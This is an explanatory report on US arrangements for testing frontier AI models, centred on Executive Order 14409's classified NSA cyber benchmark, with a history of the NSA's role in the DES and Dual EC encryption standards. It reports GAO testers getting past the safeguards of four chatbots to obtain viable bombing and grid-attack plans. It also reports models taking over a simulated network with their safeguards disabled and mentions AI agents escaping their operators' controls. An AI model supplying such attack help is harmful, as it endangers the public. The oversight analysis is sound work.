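# National-security agencies as AI standard-setters, and who verifies frontier developers' compliance

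## What has to be verified, and by whom

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly judged for themselves whether a new model is safe to release. In 2026, other parties in the United States gained a share in that judgement. In June, Executive Order 14409 made the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models have cyber capabilities dangerous enough to call for early government review. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House and promised to bring in outside auditors.

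Suppose a developer announces that a finished model is safe to release, and the NSA runs a classified test on it. The developer may learn the result, because the order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Customers, independent researchers and the public cannot see it. Whether they can rely on the developer's claim or the government's test depends first on what "safe" covers.

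### Capability, safeguards and conduct

An outsider can check three separate things. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A safeguard test measures how well the developer's protections (trained refusals, filters, account bans) prevent misuse. A compliance audit examines whether the developer did what a law, an agreement or its own policy required.

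Suppose a company called Harrow builds a model called Harrow-3. Testers switch off its protections and point it at a practice network, and it breaks in nine times out of ten. A second team spends two weeks attacking the version customers will get, with every protection on, and never gets the same help from it. So Harrow-3 is dangerous without its protections and, as far as two weeks of trying can show, hard to misuse with them. Harrow also promised in its published policy to finish safeguard testing before any customer got the model, but an auditor finds from the company's records that three customers had it ten days early. Nobody was harmed, but Harrow broke its promise, and neither test could have detected that.

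The answers would differ in other ways if the details changed. If a thief copied the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and stripped out the protections, only the capability result would still matter. If Harrow had promised only to run some tests and publish a summary, it could comply fully with its policy and still release a dangerous model with weak filters. A less capable model may harm nobody even with weak filters. Both tests apply to the version the testers had. Only Harrow's records, or direct access to its systems, can show that customers received the same one.

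Real tests have the same limits. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published the results of a test of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while an older model failed every time. The faster of the two had a median run of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from them. It is also limited as a measure of capability, because no human defenders were watching the network and a mistake in its router let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. Readers can allow for that mistake because AISI published it, but if a classified test had a comparable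 flaw, only people with access to the test could find out.

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the safeguards of four public products: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Its staff covertly asked each for help with either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. FedScoop reports in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* that all four resisted to some extent, by denying requests, removing information or suspending the account. GAO still got past the protections of each and had a plan in under 12 hours, and experts it consulted confirmed that the attacks would work. Any serious safeguard test needs this expert check, since a filter that lets through useless answers has not failed in a way that matters much. GAO ran one test per model, which is enough to show that the protections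 can fail but far too few to show how often. The tests also could not show whether a company had broken a commitment, because a developer can keep a promise to build protections even if a patient user can get around them.

The NSA's test is the same kind as AISI's. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for a process "to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". It does not provide for testing safeguards or auditing developers. Even a fully trusted NSA finding would therefore settle only the cyber part of the capability question. A model below the NSA's threshold could still have poor safeguards or worrying abilities in biology, so its developer could not fairly cite the finding as proof that the model is safe.

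### The US agencies

The NSA is part of the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has also called itself since September 2025. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) suggests that the agency hopes to see much of the industry's work, and notes that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

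The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a civilian measurement institute in the Department of Commerce, and companies mostly adopt its technical standards and guidelines by choice. The order gives NIST a consulting role in building the NSA's test but does not list it among those the NSA's director consults on the final determination.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is NIST's AI-testing unit. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (EA Crux Project, *US AI Safety Institute*, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and reworked its mission in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it had changed names again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

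The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. Its directives bind civilian agencies but not AI developers. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* identifies a CISA directive from 10 June 2026 as the clearest enforceable measure to follow the order.

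The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and heads a White House office that coordinates policy among agencies. The director does not test AI models, but the order requires the head of the NSA to consult the director and other officials.

### Five roles

Checking a developer involves five jobs, which one body could do or several could share. The first is setting the standard, which means deciding what to measure and where to set the threshold. The second is running the test, and the third is deciding what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The fourth is auditing the developer's conduct. The fifth is overseeing the tester, which means checking that the test measures what it should and that the tester applies it the same way to every company.

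The table shows who held each of these roles at the start of December 2026. An empty cell means that the arrangement assigns that role to nobody.

| Role | Under the executive order | Under voluntary arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | NIST and CAISI, through guidelines |
| Testing | NSA | CAISI, for unclassified tests |
| Deciding the consequence | NSA director, on whether a model is covered; the developer, on release | The developer |
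| Auditing the developer | | Outside auditors promised in the accord |
| Overseeing the tester | | |

On the classified side, the NSA is involved in the first three roles. The law firm Ropes & Gray called putting an intelligence agency in the lead a significant institutional choice, and noted that the criteria will not go through the public comment usual in federal standard-setting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) goes further, arguing that an agency that both writes the standard and judges by it has no qualified outsider to catch its errors.

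That objection is sound, though combining roles is not always a serious problem. The US road-safety regulator crashes cars, analyses the results and sets national safety standards, and people broadly accept this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) compares this with AI testing and explains that the regulator shares its crash data with the public. An engineer at a car company or a university can therefore dispute a result. With the NSA's test, the combined roles and the secrecy make each other worse. There is still a good case for involving the NSA, because it knows what skilled attackers do, and people without that knowledge might well write a test that measures the wrong things.

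Civilian testing is in principle more open, but it has much less capacity in practice. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations, including those for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Much of this work is therefore capability testing too. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. ABC News reported in November that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

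Under the order, the government has a limited role in deciding what happens to a "covered" model. When the NSA finds that a model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners (organisations chosen for early access) receive it. Nothing in the order may be read as a licence requirement, so the developer still decides whether to release the model. The administration has intervened outside the order at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

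For now, auditing developers depends on promises. The accord calls for outside reviews, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out that nothing released by early October gave the government's new Super Intelligence Force a part in enforcing it. A month later, the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls, and the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists independent external auditors among the recommended preparations. But that recommendation leaves open who the auditors are, what they may see and whom they answer to.

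The bottom row of the table is empty on both sides. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. Congress keeps its general powers to ask questions, and in August it began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped, but it has no standing duty to check whether the test is any good. The GAO has tested four companies' products but has no assigned role in examining how the NSA tests them.

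### Secrecy and independence

Classified information is information the government has formally marked because its disclosure could damage national security. The three US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person may handle material up to a given level. To see a particular piece of information, the person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires it. Buildings and computer systems used for classified information need separate approval.

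In the case of Harrow-3, the company's head of security might hold a Top Secret clearance from an earlier government job and still have no right to read the benchmark. The engineers who could fix a weakness might have no clearance, and so might never learn what the test found. Hickok raises this possibility, and Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold. Hickok grants that the secrecy has a purpose, which is to keep adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. The agreements that CAISI signed with developers in May 2026 also support testing in classified environments, so the same problem could arise outside the NSA.

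Auditors use a different set of terms for independence. In a first-party assessment, an organisation checks its own product, as when Harrow tests Harrow-3. In a second-party assessment, someone with an interest in using the product, typically a customer, checks it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product.

NSA testing is at least as much second-party testing, done by a customer, as it is third-party testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that three days after the executive order, a presidential memorandum directed the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA is therefore a prospective customer for the models it assesses. A customer can be a very demanding tester because it has to use the product. But it may also want early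 access for reasons unrelated to public safety, and an outsider who sees only the finding cannot tell which motive shaped it.

An assessor can also be independent of one party but not another. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors because they do not rely on money from the developers. That addresses Harrow's influence. But the same centres work under contract to the Department of War, the NSA's parent department, so their independence from the agency that sets the standard is a separate question.

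## What happened when the NSA helped write civilian encryption standards

The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that the NSA largely controlled US cryptography policy until the 1970s. When banks and civilian agencies began to need encryption, the NSA had most of the expertise. It also had a reason to want other people's encryption to be weak, because one of its main jobs is to intercept and read communications. Its part in two civilian standards is now fairly well documented. Its secret advice on one did both good and harm, and it very probably planted a hidden weakness in the other.

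### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 and again in 1974, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which became NIST in 1988, asked for a method of encrypting the government's unclassified data. IBM offered one, and NBS asked the NSA to help evaluate it. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress, reported in 1987 that the NSA had already reviewed IBM's earlier designs during the patent process to decide whether to classify them. NBS adopted IBM's design in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

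DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks using a secret 56-bit key. Each block goes through sixteen rounds of mixing, and each round uses eight lookup tables called S-boxes. The method is public, so an attacker can try every possible key (brute force) or look for a pattern in the tables that offers a shortcut. The NSA influenced both the key length and the tables.

IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had a 128-bit key, and the design that became DES started with 64 bits. According to the NSA's own account, declassified much later, the agency pressed for 48 bits and settled for 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key allows about 72 quadrillion, 1/256 as many as a 64-bit key.

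Outsiders could see the risk at once. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) describes an August 1976 workshop where NBS officials said a brute-force search on their existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought someone could build a special machine for $10 million to $12 million that would finish the search in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

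Critics also suspected that the tables contained a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. Participants at a second workshop in 1977 judged DES to be sound, but IBM would not share all of its design criteria. The company said that the NSA had found something sensitive during testing and had asked IBM not to discuss it in public.

The Senate committee investigated these suspicions and published a short summary of a classified study. It concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, but had not tampered with the design. It noted that the agency had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which would have been reckless if the agency knew of a serious flaw. The committee also reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at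 least five to ten years. The public could not check the finding about tampering, because the evidence stayed classified.

Better evidence came from outside government. Around 1990 two academic cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a general method of attacking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. In each round DES combines the message with bits of the key by "exclusive or" (XOR), an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. When the attacker compares the two messages, the key cancels out:

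(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

The attacker can therefore follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key until it reaches a table, where the attacker has to guess the output difference. For any given input difference, a table has 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so an even spread would put two pairs on each. But in one DES table, eight of the 32 pairs with a particular input difference produce the same output difference, so guessing that output difference is right a quarter of the time. An attacker who can chain enough good guesses through the rounds and test enough pairs can recover the key.

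Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known this method by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. One design rule allowed no more than eight of the 32 pairs to share an output difference. Other rules made a difference spread into more tables from round to round, so that an attacker would need a long run of lucky guesses. As a result, Biham and Shamir's attack was impractical, because it required the target's machine to encrypt more than a thousand trillion bytes of text chosen by the attacker. IBM had kept the rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

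Coppersmith acknowledged that a stricter rule for the tables would have protected them better against linear cryptanalysis, a newer attack that needs less text. As far as he could remember, the team had not used that rule.

The NSA's share of the credit for the tables is less clear. Coppersmith, who admits to strong opinions on the subject, describes mainly IBM's work. Edward Felten of Princeton credits the NSA with improving them. He and Steve Lipner of Microsoft were among the seven experts who advised on the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review described below. Lipner wrote that Lucifer's original tables, despite the 128-bit key, would have given significantly less than 56 bits' worth of protection against anyone who knew differential cryptanalysis. If he is right, users at first gained more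 security from the better tables than they lost from the shorter key.

The short DES key is harder to defend. Felten knew of no technical justification for cutting it from 64 bits to 56, since the longer version would have run just as fast, and NIST no longer had a written record of how the decision was made. Lipner thought the reduction from Lucifer's 128 bits at least made DES easier to build into the chips of the time. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. A comparable search for a 64-bit key would have taken the machine about 20 months.

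The scientists the Senate committee consulted were probably right that the Data Encryption Standard would be secure for five to ten years, but the government kept renewing it for two decades. Because the algorithm was public, users did not have to wait for a replacement. Some encrypted everything three times with two different keys, which made brute-force attacks infeasible.

The secret advice therefore had mixed results. Outsiders knew the key's length, so they could calculate its weakness in 1976, but they could not tell whether the tables were strong or sabotaged until academic research caught up with what IBM and the NSA knew, more than a decade later.

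### Congress gives civilian standards to a civilian agency

In September 1984 President Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, that made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of government telecommunications and computer systems. Because the directive covered sensitive unclassified information as well as classified material, it gave an intelligence agency a say in civilian departments' computer security. Many in Congress objected, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the job of writing standards for unclassified federal systems to NBS (now NIST), which could still draw on the NSA's technical advice. A 2002 law kept this division and requires NIST to consult the NSA.

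In practice the agencies' roles were less separate. In 1989 they signed an agreement creating a working group, with half its members from each agency, to review technical matters before NIST made them public. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and from there it might go to the president. Neither agency could act on the matter until it was resolved. Felten wrote that if this gave the NSA an effective veto over NIST's standards, the veto was inappropriate and possibly inconsistent with the law. He thought a 2010 version of the agreement fitted the law better, though it kept the advance review.

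The NSA also developed the digital-signature standard that NIST issued in the 1990s. The standard could prove who had sent a message but could not exchange secret keys, a feature many buyers wanted. Lipner, who worked for a vendor at the time, recalls that people in the industry suspected the NSA of trying to slow the spread of encryption. Almost all of them used a rival algorithm instead.

NIST also adopted a standard for "escrowed encryption", first meant for a telephone device. Two government agencies, one of them NIST, held parts of a master key so that investigators with a court order could listen to a call. The encryption algorithm was classified, and NIST left the technical details out of the published standard. This is perhaps the nearest precedent for a civilian arrangement that depends on a classified technical document. Industry and some members of Congress strongly opposed the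 standard, and it was gone by the early 2000s. They objected to its secrecy, but also to the access it was designed to give the government.

### The random-number generator with a possible back door

Encryption depends on random numbers. A computer collects a little real randomness and uses a pseudorandom number generator to stretch it into a long stream of numbers. It sends some of those numbers across the network unencrypted and turns others into secret keys. If an attacker can use the visible numbers to predict the secret ones, they can decrypt the messages no matter how strong the cipher is.

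In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four such generators. The NSA had contributed two of them, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) found no document from the time that named the NSA as the generator's source.

Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy a particular equation and that can be added together. From a point Q and a whole number s, a computer can quickly find sQ, which is Q added to itself s times. The reverse is practically impossible: given only Q and sQ, nobody can recover s if the numbers are large enough. The standard specifies two fixed points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, its internal state, and each step has two parts:

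- **Output.** The generator computes sQ, takes the x-coordinate of that point, drops the first 16 of its 256 bits and releases the remaining 240 bits (30 bytes).
- **New state.** The generator computes sP and keeps the x-coordinate of that point as the next value of s.

Someone who sees the output learns most of the x-coordinate of sQ. To predict the next output, they need sP. The mathematics of this curve guarantees that P is some multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. Anyone who knows d can multiply the output point by it:

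d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, and from it the attacker can calculate all later output. Suppose d is 5 and the current state is 7. The generator outputs the x-coordinate of 7Q and then takes its new state from 7P. The attacker multiplies 7Q by 5 and gets 35Q, which is 7 times 5Q, or 7P. In the real standard, d would be about 77 digits long, and nobody can work it out from P and Q. But someone who created Q by multiplying P by a number they chose could find d easily.

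The attacker can try all 65,536 possible values of the 16 missing bits. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, Shumow and Ferguson showed that only about half of those values give an x-coordinate on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,768 candidates for the next state. (Each x-coordinate belongs to two points, but both lead to the same state.) The attacker uses each candidate to predict the next two bytes of output and discards it if the prediction is wrong. A wrong candidate passes by chance about once in 65,536 times, so on average about 0.5 wrong candidates should survive. In all of Shumow and Ferguson's experiments, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state uniquely. If a wrong candidate did survive, a few more bytes would rule it out.

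### How Dual EC became a standard and stayed one

NIST had several chances to remove this possibility. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the NIST authors, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that it was in essence the public half of a key pair with a random private half. He wrote that Q could also have been generated in a way that made d much harder for anyone to know, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Other members of the industry committee working on the same text found the possible back door in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices already used them.

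NIST compromised by adding an appendix that explained how users could generate their own points. But NIST recommended the NSA's points, and a product had to use them to pass the government's certification tests. A company selling certified products with Dual EC therefore could not protect its customers by changing Q.

In 2006, before NIST finished the standard, researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the generator's output was not properly random. The obvious repair, releasing fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the back door. If the generator had dropped half of the bits, as Shumow and Ferguson later suggested, an attacker would have had to try 2^128 values instead of 65,536. The NSA said no repair was needed, and NIST accepted this.

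A revision in March 2007 made the generator easier to attack. Some software mixed fresh data into the state before each request, and under the 2006 version this often broke the link between the output an attacker could see and the next state. The revision restored the link by updating the state once more at the end of each request, although the attacker still had to guess the fresh data. The official purpose was to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the internal state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have protected them better. This suggests that the revision may have been meant to help an attacker, but outsiders could not easily distinguish that from clumsy design.

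Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both of Microsoft, gave the first public warning at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door, and they said they did not know whether the designer knew d. That November, Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied to him that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers and would not withdraw the algorithm. Most cryptographers assumed nobody would use it.

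On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. The Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in Dual EC. Dozens of certified software libraries offered Dual EC, and it was the default in RSA Security's BSAFE product. According to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), RSA warned developers against using that default two weeks after the news reports. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default.

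The number of people this put at risk is disputed. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) describes the algorithm as not widely used because of the old suspicions, and NIST told reviewers that certification of more than 50 products did not prove wide use. But the attack was practical against software that did use it. Bernstein and other researchers replaced the two points in several libraries with points for which they knew d, then attacked the protocol that secures web pages. On a 16-processor cluster, the attack took under three seconds against one version of BSAFE, about an hour against another, and up to three hours against Microsoft's library.

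The NSA has never publicly confirmed any of this. In May 2014 Richard George, a former technical director on its defensive side, said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had expected nobody else to adopt anything so slow and ugly. He also said no one had shown the attack working in real life, though the researchers had posted their results the month before. His account could explain why the NSA wanted Dual EC in the standard, but not why Johnson could not discuss a safer Q or why the NSA would pay a company to make the generator its default. Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. That is a fair reading of the evidence, although nobody outside the agency can prove that it kept d.

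### What the review of NIST found

NIST advised against using Dual EC within days of the 2013 reports and withdrew its support in April 2014. It also asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how it developed cryptographic standards. The board recruited seven experts, including Vint Cerf of Google and Ron Rivest of MIT. In July 2014 it published their individual reports along with its own recommendations.

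The experts whose reports dealt most closely with the episode found that NIST could not check what it was told, but they did not think it had wanted a trapdoor. NIST had no experts in elliptic curves on its staff when it was writing the standard. In an internal draft that tried to explain why Dual EC was secure, Kelsey left a note asking for help from "one of the NSA guys" and another admitting that he was "really blowing smoke". Lipner found that NIST handled questions about the algorithm informally and kept no clear record of how it answered them.

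One NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. Felten argued that including the algorithm would have been a mistake even if the NSA had been entirely honest, because suspicion alone was enough to put people off the standard. NIST could have easily avoided the suspicion by choosing new points at random in a public ceremony.

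The board's main recommendation on the NSA was that NIST may seek the agency's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". The board also called for more cryptographers on NIST's staff, more use of outside experts and, where appropriate, open competitions to choose algorithms. Several of the experts cited the Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced DES, as a model because NIST had chosen it through an open competition. NIST included the recommendations in the revised procedures it finalised in March 2016.

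Some doubts remained after the review because the NSA had also supplied the starting values, or seeds, for a set of elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. NIST could confirm that the curves came from those seeds, but not how many seeds the NSA had tried first. If the agency secretly knew that one curve in a million was weak, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. There is no evidence that it did, and public research gives no sign of a class of weak curves large enough for this to work. Felten still recommended generating new curves through a public process to remove the doubt.

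### How far the comparison with an AI test goes

Outsiders found these faults because they could read the algorithms. Biham and Shamir tested the DES tables without help from IBM or the NSA, and Shumow and Ferguson needed little more than the text of the standard. Easy access helped a lot, but the industry version of the Dual EC standard was available only to people who paid for it, and Kelsey later conceded that its public review had been "not very public".

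But publication did not fix anything by itself. NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC six years after the warning about it, and only because classified documents had leaked. Critics have an effect only if someone with authority over the standard is willing to act on what they find.

Parts of this history apply directly to the NSA's AI test. The agency again knows more than the civilians involved, and it again has interests besides public safety because it will probably use the models it tests. The civilian check is also weaker than it was for encryption. NIST had the legal power to refuse the NSA's advice on Dual EC, though it didn't use it. Under the 2026 order, NIST advises and the NSA's director makes the finding.

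AI tests need more secrecy than encryption standards do. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, so publishing DES did not make its users less secure. A test of hacking ability can lose its value once people have seen the tasks, because developers can train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, and adversaries can learn what the government is able to detect. This is a reason to hide the tasks, and it never applied to the constants in Dual EC. It is a weaker reason to hide who wrote the test, how they checked it for errors and how often it has been wrong.

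A back door in an encryption standard spreads to every product that follows the standard, whereas a faulty AI test leaves the model unchanged but can let a dangerous model through without review or hold up a harmless one. Outsiders can partly check for this by running their own tests on a model once it is released.

Even so, outside researchers have much less to work with than the critics of DES had. In 1977 the design criteria were secret, but the key length and the tables were published, so anyone could look for weaknesses in them. Outsiders can't see the AI test's tasks, threshold or results. A researcher who finds that a released model can break into well-defended networks may have found a mistake by the NSA, but can't know that unless somebody discloses how the agency classified the model.

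## How the classified test decides which models are covered

The NSA keeps the test's tasks and threshold secret, but part of the procedure is public. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set a 60-day deadline for building a classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for submitting models to it. The order assigned this work to the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director).

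### From the developer's question to the trusted partners

Suppose Harrow is training a successor, Harrow-4, and its engineers suspect that the model will be good at breaking into networks. The company can ask the government during development whether Harrow-4 counts as a covered frontier model, but it doesn't have to. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out in its WSGR Data Advisor that the order sets no time limit for a reply, so the company can't plan a release date around the answer.

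The government then runs its benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that allows models' results to be compared. The order does not specify the tasks, what counts as an "advanced" cyber capability, or whose staff run the test. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order relies on existing appropriations and does not make clear what resources the benchmark will have.

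Next, the NSA's director decides whether Harrow-4 is covered. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. None of them can veto the decision.

If Harrow-4 is covered, Harrow may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Those partners get access before the public, and the order sets no interval between the two releases, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), President Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to hinder the country's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks called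 the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

During those 30 days, the government has to keep the model confidential, protect the developer's intellectual property, and guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

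Finally, Harrow and the government together choose the trusted partners. Anthropic had already done something similar by itself. When it discovered how well its Claude Mythos model could find unknown software flaws, it delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 cyber-defence organisations so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. The order offers other developers a similar arrangement, but the government helps choose who gets early access. De Mooy (2026) complained in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government had not published how it chose the organisations it had approved for early access that summer.

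Harrow can refuse to take part. Section 3 may not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Under the text, though, the designation itself does not depend on the developer's consent. "You can't decline the label," Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. But in practice the NSA needs a model to test. If Harrow keeps Harrow-4 to itself, the agency may have nothing to test until the model is public, when early access is no longer useful.

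The order attaches no penalty to the label, but developers have good reason to care about it because the government could also use powers from outside the order. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the Biden administration required developers to provide information under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make demands on private industry. It adds that the ban on licensing does not mention export controls, and that a model the NSA has found dangerous is an obvious candidate for them. Commerce used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, ten days after Trump signed the order.

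A developer that thinks the label is wrong has few ways to challenge it. The evidence is classified, and the standard has no public definition. The order also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so Harrow would have to base a challenge on another law.

### What "such a determination" means

Section 3 of the order is ambiguous about what the NSA's director decides. It requires the three officials to build the benchmark and "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered. The next sentence requires the director to make "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has crossed it.

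The order can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the director sets the threshold, and the order doesn't name anyone to apply it to each model. On the second, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA set the threshold together, and the director applies it. WSGR Data Advisor, Hickok and DiMolfetta all take the second view. That view is probably correct, because on the first reading the order would give three officials the job of setting the threshold in one sentence and take it away from two of them in the next. The second reading also gives two civilian departments a formal say in the standard, even if they lack the NSA's knowledge of the subject and will find it hard to challenge the agency.

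On either reading, the determination covers only cyber capability, and section 3 provides for no audit of the developer.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August 2026. On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been finished in time, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many people had expected to read the framework. The official said the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone just because it was unclassified.

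Reports disagree about what the companies knew of the framework and whether they accepted it. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. The next day, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said those companies and Meta had yet to see details. Both could be true if the final version differed from the draft. Later that day, the White House met with developers. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the developers reviewed a "current draft", that companies "may choose" to participate, and that it was unclear whether the text was final. Two days after the meeting, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies present had agreed to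 the arrangement.

No company's signature is public, and a company can tell officials in a meeting that it has no objection without promising to submit its next model. The safest conclusion is that the large developers did not oppose the framework, which is much weaker than committing to use it.

Everything known about the contents comes from unnamed people. Nolan's sources said that a model must be closed (available only through its developer), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and present a national-security risk to fall under the framework. A person familiar with the White House briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions.

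These conditions differ from the order's, which mentions only cyber capability. A "state-of-the-art" condition is relative, so meeting it takes more capability as the industry improves. Suppose Harrow-4 is covered in 2026 because it can take over a company's network, and a smaller developer builds a model with the same ability in 2028. The second model is just as useful to a criminal, but it may no longer be state of the art, and the framework could exclude it even if it scores above the NSA's threshold.

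The exemption for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, has a similar effect. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the vetting would not apply to such models, which were not yet as capable as the best closed ones. The government loses little by exempting Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, since they were unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA, and the agency can download the models after release like anyone else. It loses more by exempting American developers. A check before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because a company can withdraw a closed model if a flaw turns up later but can't recall copies of an open one. Some open-weight developers dislike the exemption, telling Nolan that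 customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

Nolan also reported that companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and that a mix of administration officials would run the review. Waiting for a launch-ready model lets the government examine something close to what customers will get. It also weakens Sacks's argument that a 30-day review need not delay a release. Developers normally spend weeks preparing a model for the public after training it, and a review could run alongside that work. But if the review begins when that work is done, the developer may have to wait.

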